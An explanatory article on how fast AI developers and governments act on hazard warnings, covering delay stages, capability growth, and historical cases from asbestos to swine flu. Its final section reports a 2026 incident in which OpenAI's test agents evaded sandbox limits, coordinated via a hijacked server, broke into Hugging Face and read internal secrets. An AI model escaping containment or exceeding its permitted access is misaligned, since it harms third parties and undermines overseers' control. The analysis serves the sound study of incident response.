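# How quickly AI developers and governments act on emerging AI hazards, and what speeds early action

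## The stages between a warning and action

Response delay is the time between the first available warning of a hazard and a measure that reduces it. In AI safety and governance, the term applies mainly to the companies that build AI systems and to the governments with authority over those companies. Either may learn of a dangerous capability or a pattern of misbehaviour well before it does large harm, then take days, months or years to act. Similar delays occur in responses to epidemics, bank failures, aircraft defects and famines. Epidemiologists in particular have learned to time each step between an outbreak and the response to it.

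### Terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible serious harm, whether or not harm has occurred. A model able to break into hospital networks is a hazard even if nobody has asked it to. A *warning* is information that would lead a competent observer to take a hazard seriously, such as a test result or an engineer's memo. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, and it can also be a warning. *Early action* is a measure that reduces a hazard before it causes large harm.

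The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed slightly different definitions, meant to give regulators in different countries a common vocabulary. OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that cause actual harm, for example to health, property or critical infrastructure, and uses "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. If an AI agent leaves its test environment but damages nothing, that event is a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The definitions above class it as an incident because the agent exceeded its limits, and the hazard is whatever allowed it to. The wider sense of "incident" suits the study of delay, since harmless breaches are among the most useful warnings. OECD's formal paper, *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), presents its wording as a clarification that avoids being overly prescriptive.

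A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes all three as explicitly aiming to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. Frontier developers often have the first evidence of a hazard because they test their models before anyone else can use them.

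### Six stages

Between the first sign of a hazard and an effective measure, six things have to happen:

1. A sign of the hazard occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone understands what it means.
4. The information reaches a person able to act.
5. That person decides what to do.
6. The measure takes effect.

If t₁ to t₆ are the dates of the six stages, the total delay is t₆ − t₁, the sum of the five intervals between consecutive dates.

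In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer tests a new model overnight, and on day 0 the model finds a password and uses it to open a server outside the test. The log records this, but staff review the logs only every three weeks. An engineer reads the entry on day 20 and attributes it to a fault in the test software. On day 26 a security colleague works out what happened. Their report passes through two managers and on day 29 reaches the safety committee, which alone can restrict the tests. The committee meets every four weeks, and on day 50 it votes to cut the test machines off from the rest of the network. Engineers finish disconnecting them on day 54.

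| Stage | Day | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sign occurs | 0 | – |
| Someone notices | 20 | 20 |
| Someone understands | 26 | 6 |
| Report reaches the committee | 29 | 3 |
| Committee decides | 50 | 21 |
| Measure takes effect | 54 | 4 |

A direct line from the security team to the committee, which a company might well set up after an episode like this, would not make the engineers finish any sooner. It would remove the three days the report spent with managers, but the report would then arrive on day 26 and the committee would still not meet until day 50. Reading the logs weekly would make a much bigger difference. If the engineer sees the entry on day 7 and everyone else works at the same pace, the report arrives on day 16, in time for the committee's earlier meeting on day 22, and the engineers finish on day 26. Noticing the entry 13 days earlier therefore brings the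 finish forward by 28 days. Without that change, a committee able to meet within a day of receiving the report would bring the finish forward from day 54 to day 34.

So the effect of speeding up a stage depends on what comes after it. If each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends, saving a day at any stage shortens the total by a day, though short stages have fewer days to save. But if a later stage is a bottleneck with its own timetable, the days saved earlier can be lost to waiting. A backlog has the same effect. If a committee receives eight reports a week and can examine only five, a faster channel just means that reports join the queue sooner.

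In public health, the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* sets targets of at most seven days to detect an infectious disease outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the early response. According to the Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a study of 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019 found a median of eight days to detection and three to notification. A review of 41 public health events found that 71% met the notification target, 54% met the detection target and 49% met the response target.

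Most of the delay in responding to Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus disease, a form of Ebola, came before health workers detected it. According to a presentation published by IANPHI (2023), the association of national public health institutes, the disease emerged on 5 August, health workers detected it and notified the authorities on 17 September, and the early response followed on 26 September. Detection took 43 of those 52 days (the presentation gives 46, which does not match its dates). Meeting the seven-day response target would have saved two days. Global Health NOW (2026) reports that Uganda's health authorities used timings like these to find the weak points in their system, and that when another Ebola case emerged in 2025, they detected the outbreak in 10 days and started a response in one. This is encouraging, but it is one outbreak, and starting a response is an easier target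 to meet than completing one.

The public-health targets do not date the decision separately; their response interval covers both making the decision and carrying it out. For AI, the two are worth timing separately. A company or ministry can have a clear warning for months without deciding anything, even when the measure itself, such as withdrawing access to a model, may take only an afternoon. In other cases, the decision is quick but carrying it out takes months of engineering or legislation.

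The first date is often the hardest to establish. Investigators have to reconstruct when an outbreak began, and in an AI case they also have to judge when the available information would have persuaded a competent observer. After a disaster, almost any old memo can look as if it should have been enough. The length of a delay also doesn't show who caused it. Suppose the developer in the example tells a regulator on day 60, and the regulator imposes an effective restriction on day 70. The government's response delay is 70 days, but the regulator is responsible for at most 10 of them.

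### Growth during a delay

Calendar time is a poor measure of delay when the hazard is growing. If a capability doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) during a delay of d months.

The best-known estimates of T come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a task takes skilled people when METR predicts that the model will succeed at it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this number measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model can work unattended.

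METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and found the same pace over the whole period, but doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven.

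Suppose, for illustration, that a legislature needs 18 months to pass a law. If capability doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/7), or about 6, before the law passes. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/4), or about 23, in the same 18 months.

Other estimates of the doubling time give different multipliers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber tasks separately. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two new models then substantially exceeded both trends. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, citing the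 news site The Information.

| Doubling time | Growth over the 54 days of the example | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.3 times | 14 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 23 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 89 days | 1.5 times | about 70 times |

The assumed doubling time hardly affects how much capability grows during a delay of weeks, but it makes a very large difference over a year and a half. Most of the growth comes late in that period. If capability doubles every four months, shortening the process from 18 months to 14 halves the level of capability when the law takes effect, whichever of the six stages is shortened.

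The doubling time may also change during the delay. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four halfway through the 18-month delay, the multiplier would be 2^(9/7 + 9/4), or about 12, which is about twice what legislators who had planned on the old pace would have expected.

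*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The formula uses only the doubling time, so such errors should have little effect on it. METR's harder tasks may also have attracted stronger human testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

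A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks may not reflect real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data on the work that AI models do inside the companies that build them. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. This gap would cancel out of the growth formula if it were constant, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. That finding covers only four months and depends on his adjustments. Still, METR's newest tests support his argument in one respect. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom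 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The larger multipliers are most credible for work whose results a computer can check, which includes a good deal of hacking but much less of the work of planning a research programme.

The danger a model poses depends not only on its capability but also on who has access to it, what safeguards surround it and whether defenders can use the same abilities. A model that can finish an eight-hour task is therefore not twice as dangerous as one that can finish a four-hour task. Danger can also rise in steps, because a slight improvement to a model that manages nine-tenths of a cyberattack without help may take it from doing no damage to doing a great deal. The multiplier does give a rough idea of how far the technology has moved since the warning, and so of how likely a measure designed for the old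 model is to fit the new one.

### The pacing problem and the quality of a response

Writers on technology policy have a related idea, the *pacing problem*: law and regulation change more slowly than the technology they govern. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls it probably the greatest challenge for effective governance. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains in the same publication that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to develop. (At a four-month doubling time, four years would multiply capability by 4,096. Nobody has observed that pace for anything like four years, and the formula is not much use at that distance.)

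The pacing problem concerns two rates of change and does not depend on a particular hazard, whereas response delay concerns one actor's response to one hazard. Either can occur without the other. A government with badly outdated statutes may still act within days of a warning by using an old power or persuading a company to hold back a release, while a government with an excellent new AI law may leave a report unread for months. The two problems overlap when the only effective measure requires new legislation, because the decision to act cannot take effect until the whole legislative process is complete.

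A fast response is not necessarily a good one. The warning may turn out to be a false alarm, and whether to act or wait on partial evidence is a separate question. The hazard may also be real but the measure ineffective. Public-health practice partly guards against this. In the 7-1-7 milestones as the National Academies present them, the response date is the day all the relevant early measures were complete, not the day a team started work. Even complete measures can fail to stop an outbreak.

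In the invented case, the developer could have blocked the address of the one server the model opened, perhaps within an hour of the engineer reading the log, but the model could still have reached every other machine on the network. Response delay runs until a measure works, so the block would not have ended it. If managers had then mistaken the block for a fix and closed the case, the next breach would have had to go through all six stages again.

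## When to act on incomplete evidence

Acting sooner helps only if the action is worth taking, and nobody can be sure of that when a warning first appears. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

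The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term *evidence dilemma* for the same problem in AI policy. Precautions based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or with no remedy at all if AI capabilities jump suddenly. The term soon entered policy advice, including *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that measures adopted too early can become entrenched even if they don't work. Collingridge's point therefore applies to regulations too, since a rule is easiest to change before organizations have set up their compliance work around it.

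### The action threshold

A simple rule weighs the two errors against each other. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss that action would prevent, and C the cost of acting. On average, acting prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

The quantity C / (r × L) is the action threshold, the lowest probability at which acting makes sense.

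Suppose a frontier developer sees signs that its new model could help attackers shut down industrial machinery. Holding the model back while engineers add safeguards would cost $50 million. If the model is dangerous, the attacks would do $5 billion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of it. Holding the model back is worth the cost if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 50 million / (0.8 × 5 billion), or 1.25%. A developer that is 98% sure the model is harmless should still hold it back, because the remaining 2% is above that threshold.

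| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| Safeguards prevent only 10% of the damage | 10% |
| Damage is $500 million | 12.5% |
| Acting costs $1 billion | 25% |

The rule counts losses to everyone. A developer that counted only its own losses, and expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, would calculate a threshold ten times higher.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $5 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $50 million. That is reasonable for a government that makes hundreds of such decisions, since its good and bad luck will roughly even out. It is less reasonable for a loss nobody could recover from, and many people would want a lower threshold there. The rule stops being useful when the loss is human extinction, because almost any probability above zero then justifies almost any cost, and the decision depends on a probability that nobody knows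 how to estimate.

### Acting on a noisy alarm

Warnings often come from tests that are sometimes wrong. Suppose 1% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of the models that have it and 5% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 that have the ability and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. That makes 585 flagged models, of which 90 have the ability, so a flagged model has about a 15% chance of having it.

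Most of the alarms are therefore false, but it is still right to act on every one, because 15% is about twelve times the threshold. Holding back all 585 flagged models would cost about $29 billion and prevent $360 billion of damage. Without the test, the probability is 1%, which is below the threshold, so the developer should release the model. If the model passes the test, the probability falls to about 0.1%. With everything else unchanged, an alarm would still justify action even if the test flagged up to about 70% of harmless models.

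An organisation that followed this policy would be wrong in 11 of every 13 interventions. Its critics would easily find examples of mistaken interventions, and an official who judged the policy by how often it was right would abandon it.

A more expensive measure requires stronger evidence. If holding the model back costs $1 billion, the probability threshold for acting is 25%, and one failed test is not enough to reach it. If the model also fails a second test with the same error rates, the probability rises to about 77%. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent, which is doubtful if the same team wrote both.

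### Waiting and reversible measures

The developer could also run a second test before taking the cheaper measure. Waiting has an advantage, since the developer avoids spending C if the alarm turns out to be false. It also has a price, because the share of the loss that action can prevent usually shrinks. Call that share r₀ today and r₁ after the wait, and assume generously that the wait settles the question. Waiting is better when

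(1 − p) × C > p × (r₀ − r₁) × L.

After a failed test, p is 15.4%. The left side is then about $42 million, and the right side is $769 million multiplied by the fall in r. Waiting is worthwhile only if r falls by less than 5.5 percentage points, from 80% to no lower than 74.5%. Real investigations rarely settle the question completely, which makes waiting even less attractive. For the $1 billion measure, acting on one failed test isn't worthwhile, so the developer should investigate first, and should act on a confirmed hazard as long as action can still prevent more than 20% of the damage.

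How fast r falls depends on the hazard. If customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw access later, although some damage may already be done. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the file of numbers that lets anyone run a copy, it cannot recall them, and r falls sharply within hours.

The threshold for reversible measures should be lower because a false alarm costs less. Suppose the $50 million is the cost of holding the model back for a year, and a thorough investigation takes a month. If the developer releases the model as soon as the investigation clears it, a false alarm costs about $4 million. The developer pays the full $50 million only if the hazard is real, so the threshold drops from 1.25% to about 0.1%.

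This works only if someone lifts the measure. An expiry date helps, because otherwise an official has to take responsibility for declaring the hazard gone. The *International AI Safety Report* says companies and governments are developing early warning systems that may ease the evidence dilemma. Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Requiring evidence before release keeps r high during the wait, because the model stays unreleased until the evidence arrives.

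### The record of late action

The best-known collection of late responses is *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), which the European Environment Agency published. It contains 14 case studies of hazards to health and the environment. The editors asked each contributor to date the first credible scientific warning and the main actions or inactions that followed (European Environment Agency, *Twelve late lessons*).

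In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers and reported that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg trace the response in *Asbestos*. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people in one workroom. Murray added that employers were by then making considerable efforts to control dust. Nobody checked the claim about the deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos-related disease off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the evidence of harm.

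Britain introduced asbestos dust controls in 1931, after a study found the lung disease asbestosis in 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under those rules before 1969. A complete ban on new use took effect in 1999. Counting from 1898, it took 33 years to introduce the controls and 101 years to ban new use.

Waiting also produced little information. Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time doctors could measure the harm from one period's dust, factories had usually reduced dust levels, and managers could say that the current levels were safe. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". AI may have the same problem on a much shorter timescale if developers replace each model before anyone has finished studying its effects.

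Gee and Greenberg also cite an estimate that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer asbestos victims, out of an expected 52,600, if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. By 1965, most experts already accepted that asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, so it is not neutral, but because asbestos diseases take so long to appear, 28 more years of exposure were bound to matter a great deal.

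Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, drew a faster response. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. North America had eliminated most aerosol uses by 1978. In 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the global phase-out. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, modelled a world that had started replacing CFCs in 1975. In the model, ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere return to their 1980 level about 20 years sooner. The Antarctic ozone hole still forms, though smaller, because earlier emissions had made it unavoidable, which means that r in the rule was below 100% on the day of the warning.

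The model is optimistic in places. It assumes that some substitutes were used from 1975, although manufacturers announced them only in 1988 or 1989, under pressure from the treaty. Willi and colleagues decline to call the historical delay unreasonable. Scientists still disagreed about ozone depletion in the 1970s, and even those who expected it thought noticeable losses were decades away.

Medicine has enough cases to measure the delay between early evidence and action. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. For about a quarter of the products, the gap was 15 years or more. The median was three years for medicines launched after 1960, but this somewhat understates the delay, since a recent medicine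 can appear in the data only if it was withdrawn quickly. Reactions were reported faster in later decades, but faster reports were not followed by faster withdrawals.

Six years overstates the response delay as defined here, because a first report may describe one doctor's suspicion about one patient, which is not always enough to persuade a competent observer. But waiting often didn't lead to much better evidence. For 71% of the withdrawals, the strongest evidence available was still case reports, though more of them had presumably accumulated by then.

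In epidemics, a delay of days can matter. The UK government imposed its first Covid-19 lockdown on 23 March 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling shows that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. The figure covers only the first wave, and some of those deaths might have been postponed to the second. The Inquiry also concluded that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. If so, delay made the eventual measure more burdensome as well as less effective, and a rule that treats C as fixed understates the harm of waiting.

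### The record of false alarms

A false alarm is a warning that leads to action against a hazard that was absent or minor. For example, in late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole US population. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that 40 million people were vaccinated and that the expected epidemic did not occur.

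The vaccine, meanwhile, seemed to cause harm. By mid-December the Center for Disease Control (CDC) had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, and the CDC suspended the programme. The government had spent more than $120 million directly on the programme, and the more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost it another $100 million.

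Ford's decision seems reasonable given what was known when he made it. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, its $135 million budget was justified if the probability of a pandemic exceeded about 7%. At the eventual cost of some $220 million, the threshold was about 11%. Ford's advisers had good reason to think the probability was higher than that, because in their experience a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. Hansen and Tickner also think it is far from obvious, even in hindsight, that mass vaccination was an overreaction.

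The choice of measure was the weaker part of the decision. One member of the CDC's advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The minutes record no real discussion of this proposal. By some accounts, the CDC's director and a few colleagues dismissed it during a break because they thought distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since only about a quarter of the doses in the 1957 pandemic had reached people before the big outbreaks. But stockpiling was the reversible option, and it would have left time to learn more. In a British study soon afterward, researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, and four developed only minor symptoms. The committee should at least have compared the lives that faster vaccination might save with the harm of injecting 200 million people who might not need it.

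To see how common such cases are, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases passed:

- the 1976 vaccination programme
- a 1977 requirement for a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which turned out to cause bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans
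- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a crop disease that returned in a milder form
- the reluctance of US regulators to allow the irradiation of food

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science remained unsettled. In most of the rest, either no regulator had acted or the critics had looked at only part of the risk.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner first published the analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and it drew a quick rebuttal. Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms but argued that the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Acid rain may be the kind of case he had in mind. The analysis counts it as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive high-altitude forests,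 although critics had complained that the general alarm was out of proportion.

The definition also excludes overreactions by the public and by companies. Vaccination rates in Britain fell when parents refused the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine because of an unfounded warning that it was linked to autism, but this case isn't among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The count would also leave out a company that dropped a harmless product for fear of lawsuits. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the total could rise from four to more than thirty.

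### How selection distorts both records

Comparing the 14 late responses with the four false alarms doesn't show that caution is nearly always right. In the earlier example, the test produced 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. A historian who studied the disasters would find only the 90 true alarms, and a journalist who collected scares would find only the 495 false ones. Even if both reported their cases accurately, neither could work out from them that an alarm had a 15% chance of being real.

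Each of the European Environment Agency's case studies began with a hazard that had proved serious and worked back to the earliest warning. For the 2001 volume, the agency looked for false alarms and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but found none it considered suitable. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency also told contributors to judge decisions by the standards of the time. That is a sensible guard against unfair blame, but it doesn't change which hazards were included. By 2013 the agency had acknowledged the lack of false alarms and commissioned Hansen and Tickner's chapter to fill the gap. Even so, the web page for its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) presents the whole project as showing how damaging it is to neglect precaution.

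The list of 88 has the opposite bias, since it came from people looking for overreaction. A few publications supplied most of the cases, and Hansen and Tickner suggest that some accusations reflect an industry strategy of manufacturing doubt. So four out of 88 is the share of false-alarm accusations that were correct, and the share of all precautionary measures that were unnecessary could be much higher or much lower.

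The medicines are a larger and more systematic sample, but they too all ended in withdrawal. The sample leaves out medicines whose first bad report proved to be a false alarm, and dangerous medicines that are still on sale. Some of the withdrawals may also have been responses to false alarms. Regulators or manufacturers withdrew 179 of the 462 products in only one country, so either the other countries were slow or that one overreacted.

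A fair estimate would start from a list of warnings made before their outcomes were known, and follow each one. None of these studies does that. The histories are better evidence about the other terms in the rule. They show how quickly r can fall, as with asbestos and CFCs, and how badly officials can underestimate C, as with the swine flu lawsuits.

### The case against precaution

Critics of precaution can accept the action threshold and still distrust anyone who uses it. The cost of a restriction, C, includes harms that don't appear in a budget. If a restriction prevents a useful treatment from being developed, nobody can identify the people who die without it. Precautions also create new hazards. John Graham, one of the critics Hansen and Tickner discuss, argues that American caution about nuclear power left the country more dependent on fossil fuels. Estimates of p and L usually come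 from people who study a hazard because they already find it alarming. If C is always too low and L is often too high, the rule will repeatedly approve bad restrictions.

Worse, a government that bans a harmless technology may never discover its mistake, because nobody gains the experience that would show the technology to be harmless. Food irradiation suggests how long such a mistake can last. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found adverse effects in animals. They could have reversed the decision at any time, but the Food and Drug Administration did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review had found the process safe.

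Part of the reply is that all of these belong in C. A government that counts the side effects of acting should also count those of waiting, and the result will sometimes favour a measure that neither side first proposed. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body, but a ban would have increased the danger of botulism, which nitrites prevent. The Department of Agriculture instead required less nitrite, combined with an additive that blocks the carcinogens. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable levels of the carcinogens and was still protected against botulism.

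The objection about hidden losses is harder to answer, because nobody can measure the value of products that were never made. It is strongest against measures that are expensive, broad or hard to undo, which should need much better evidence than a single noisy test. It is much weaker against holding back one model for a month. That delay also causes hidden losses, but they are limited, and the developer will find out fairly soon whether the alarm was false.

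This argument is weakest against measures that produce evidence, such as testing and monitoring. They are a sensible first response when the potential loss (L) is enormous and its probability (p) is little more than a guess, because a better estimate of p is then worth a lot of money. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should actively seek such evidence about AI, since the available evidence reflects the biases of whoever produced it. Its model case is the ozone layer, where scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look. The scientists had not expected noticeable losses until the middle of the twenty-first century. In May 1985 three British researchers reported the hole over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

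## How quickly AI developers have responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some tried to cheat by looking for the answers online, although they should have had no internet access. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives dates for the main events and decisions, many to the minute, so readers can time the stages of the company's response. An internal team noticed a clear warning almost at once, but OpenAI did not contain the agents until about 55 days later.

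### The Hugging Face timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents get disallowed internet access, and an internal OpenAI team sees instances of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have compromised an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
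| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

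The delay can be counted from any of the warnings:

| Warning | Days until the breach began | Days until containment |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting in late May | 46 | 55 |
| Alert of 27 June | 14 | 23 |
| Compromised server, 5 July | 6 | 15 |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | – | 4 |
| Alert of 19 July | – | 1 |

The 55 days are an estimate, and if anything a low one. Agents had written an unexpected file to the internal server as early as 20 April, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Counting from those dates gives 91 or 69 days. The estimate starts instead from the first sighting of disallowed internet access, which should have alarmed a competent observer, because a stray file would hardly have done so. It ends on 20 July, when OpenAI blocked the test and sharply restricted its research systems' network access, but the company took further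 steps after that. OpenAI says that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models that led the breach. It then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July, 64 days after the first sighting.

In July, outsiders could measure the delay only from the last alert, which would have put it at about a day. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally and mentioned none of the earlier warnings. Eight days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still listed when OpenAI realised its models were responsible among the missing facts. The August report, published 36 days after the first statement, includes the May sighting and the June advice.

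### Where the time went

The invented developer that read its logs every three weeks took 54 days to respond, largely because it was waiting for a log review and a committee meeting. OpenAI took almost exactly as long for different reasons. Its staff saw the agents' internet access around the day it began, but the people in charge of incident response did not learn its significance. On 5 July, 40 days later, they still did not know that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI has not said whether the team in May misjudged what it saw or reported it to somebody who did nothing, so the failure could lie in understanding the warning or in passing it on. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's public summary, admits weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early signs, which is consistent with either explanation.

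The hazard also grew during those weeks. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from OpenAI's talk at a security conference. It dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" experimental model to 11 June, 16 days after the sighting. That appears to be the model that later led the breach. OpenAI says it trained the model while agents could still message each other and reach the internet. It also found that during one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and improperly shared data. Training sometimes rewarded them for probing. OpenAI was unintentionally strengthening habits that its staff had already seen, a kind of growth that doubling times don't measure. If somebody had closed the gap before 11 June, the model might have had less opportunity to learn those habits.

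The alert of 27 June got further. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop, so this time the failure was in the decision. They may have accepted an innocent explanation, since a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking. But the test was supposed to measure what separate agents could do to the software in front of them, so the agents should not have been exchanging messages.

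A stopped test can also be restarted, so stopping this one needed little justification. The advice therefore looks wrong even without hindsight, though OpenAI has not published the reasons for it. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the breach, because agents in later runs carried it out, but it would have helped if it had led someone to examine the server. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before and kept it until 5 July.

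The June responders knew about the message board eight days before the leaders handling the July incident failed to recognise it. Two groups inside the company had apparently seen the same thing by then, but neither group's findings seem to have reached those leaders.

OpenAI discovered the compromised server because heavy agent activity crashed it late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found signs that agents had taken it over. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, had a rebuilt server running at 01:16, and told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July. The response was quick once someone noticed the problem, but the repair did not work for long because it blocked the agents' known route to administrator access and left them other ways out. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuild.

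The responders fixed only the software flaw that they knew someone or something had exploited. They did not know that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for weeks, which would have suggested that the agents would look for another way out. The failure to pass on the May sighting probably did the most harm in the two days before OpenAI restarted the tests.

Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July gave OpenAI another chance. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents, apparently built on tools for security research. OpenAI had been running a large hacking test with agents that same week. It wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

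Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside its own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. According to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets between the alert and that response, including keys to its internal systems. The link to the earlier breach emerged on 20 July, partly by luck. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach.

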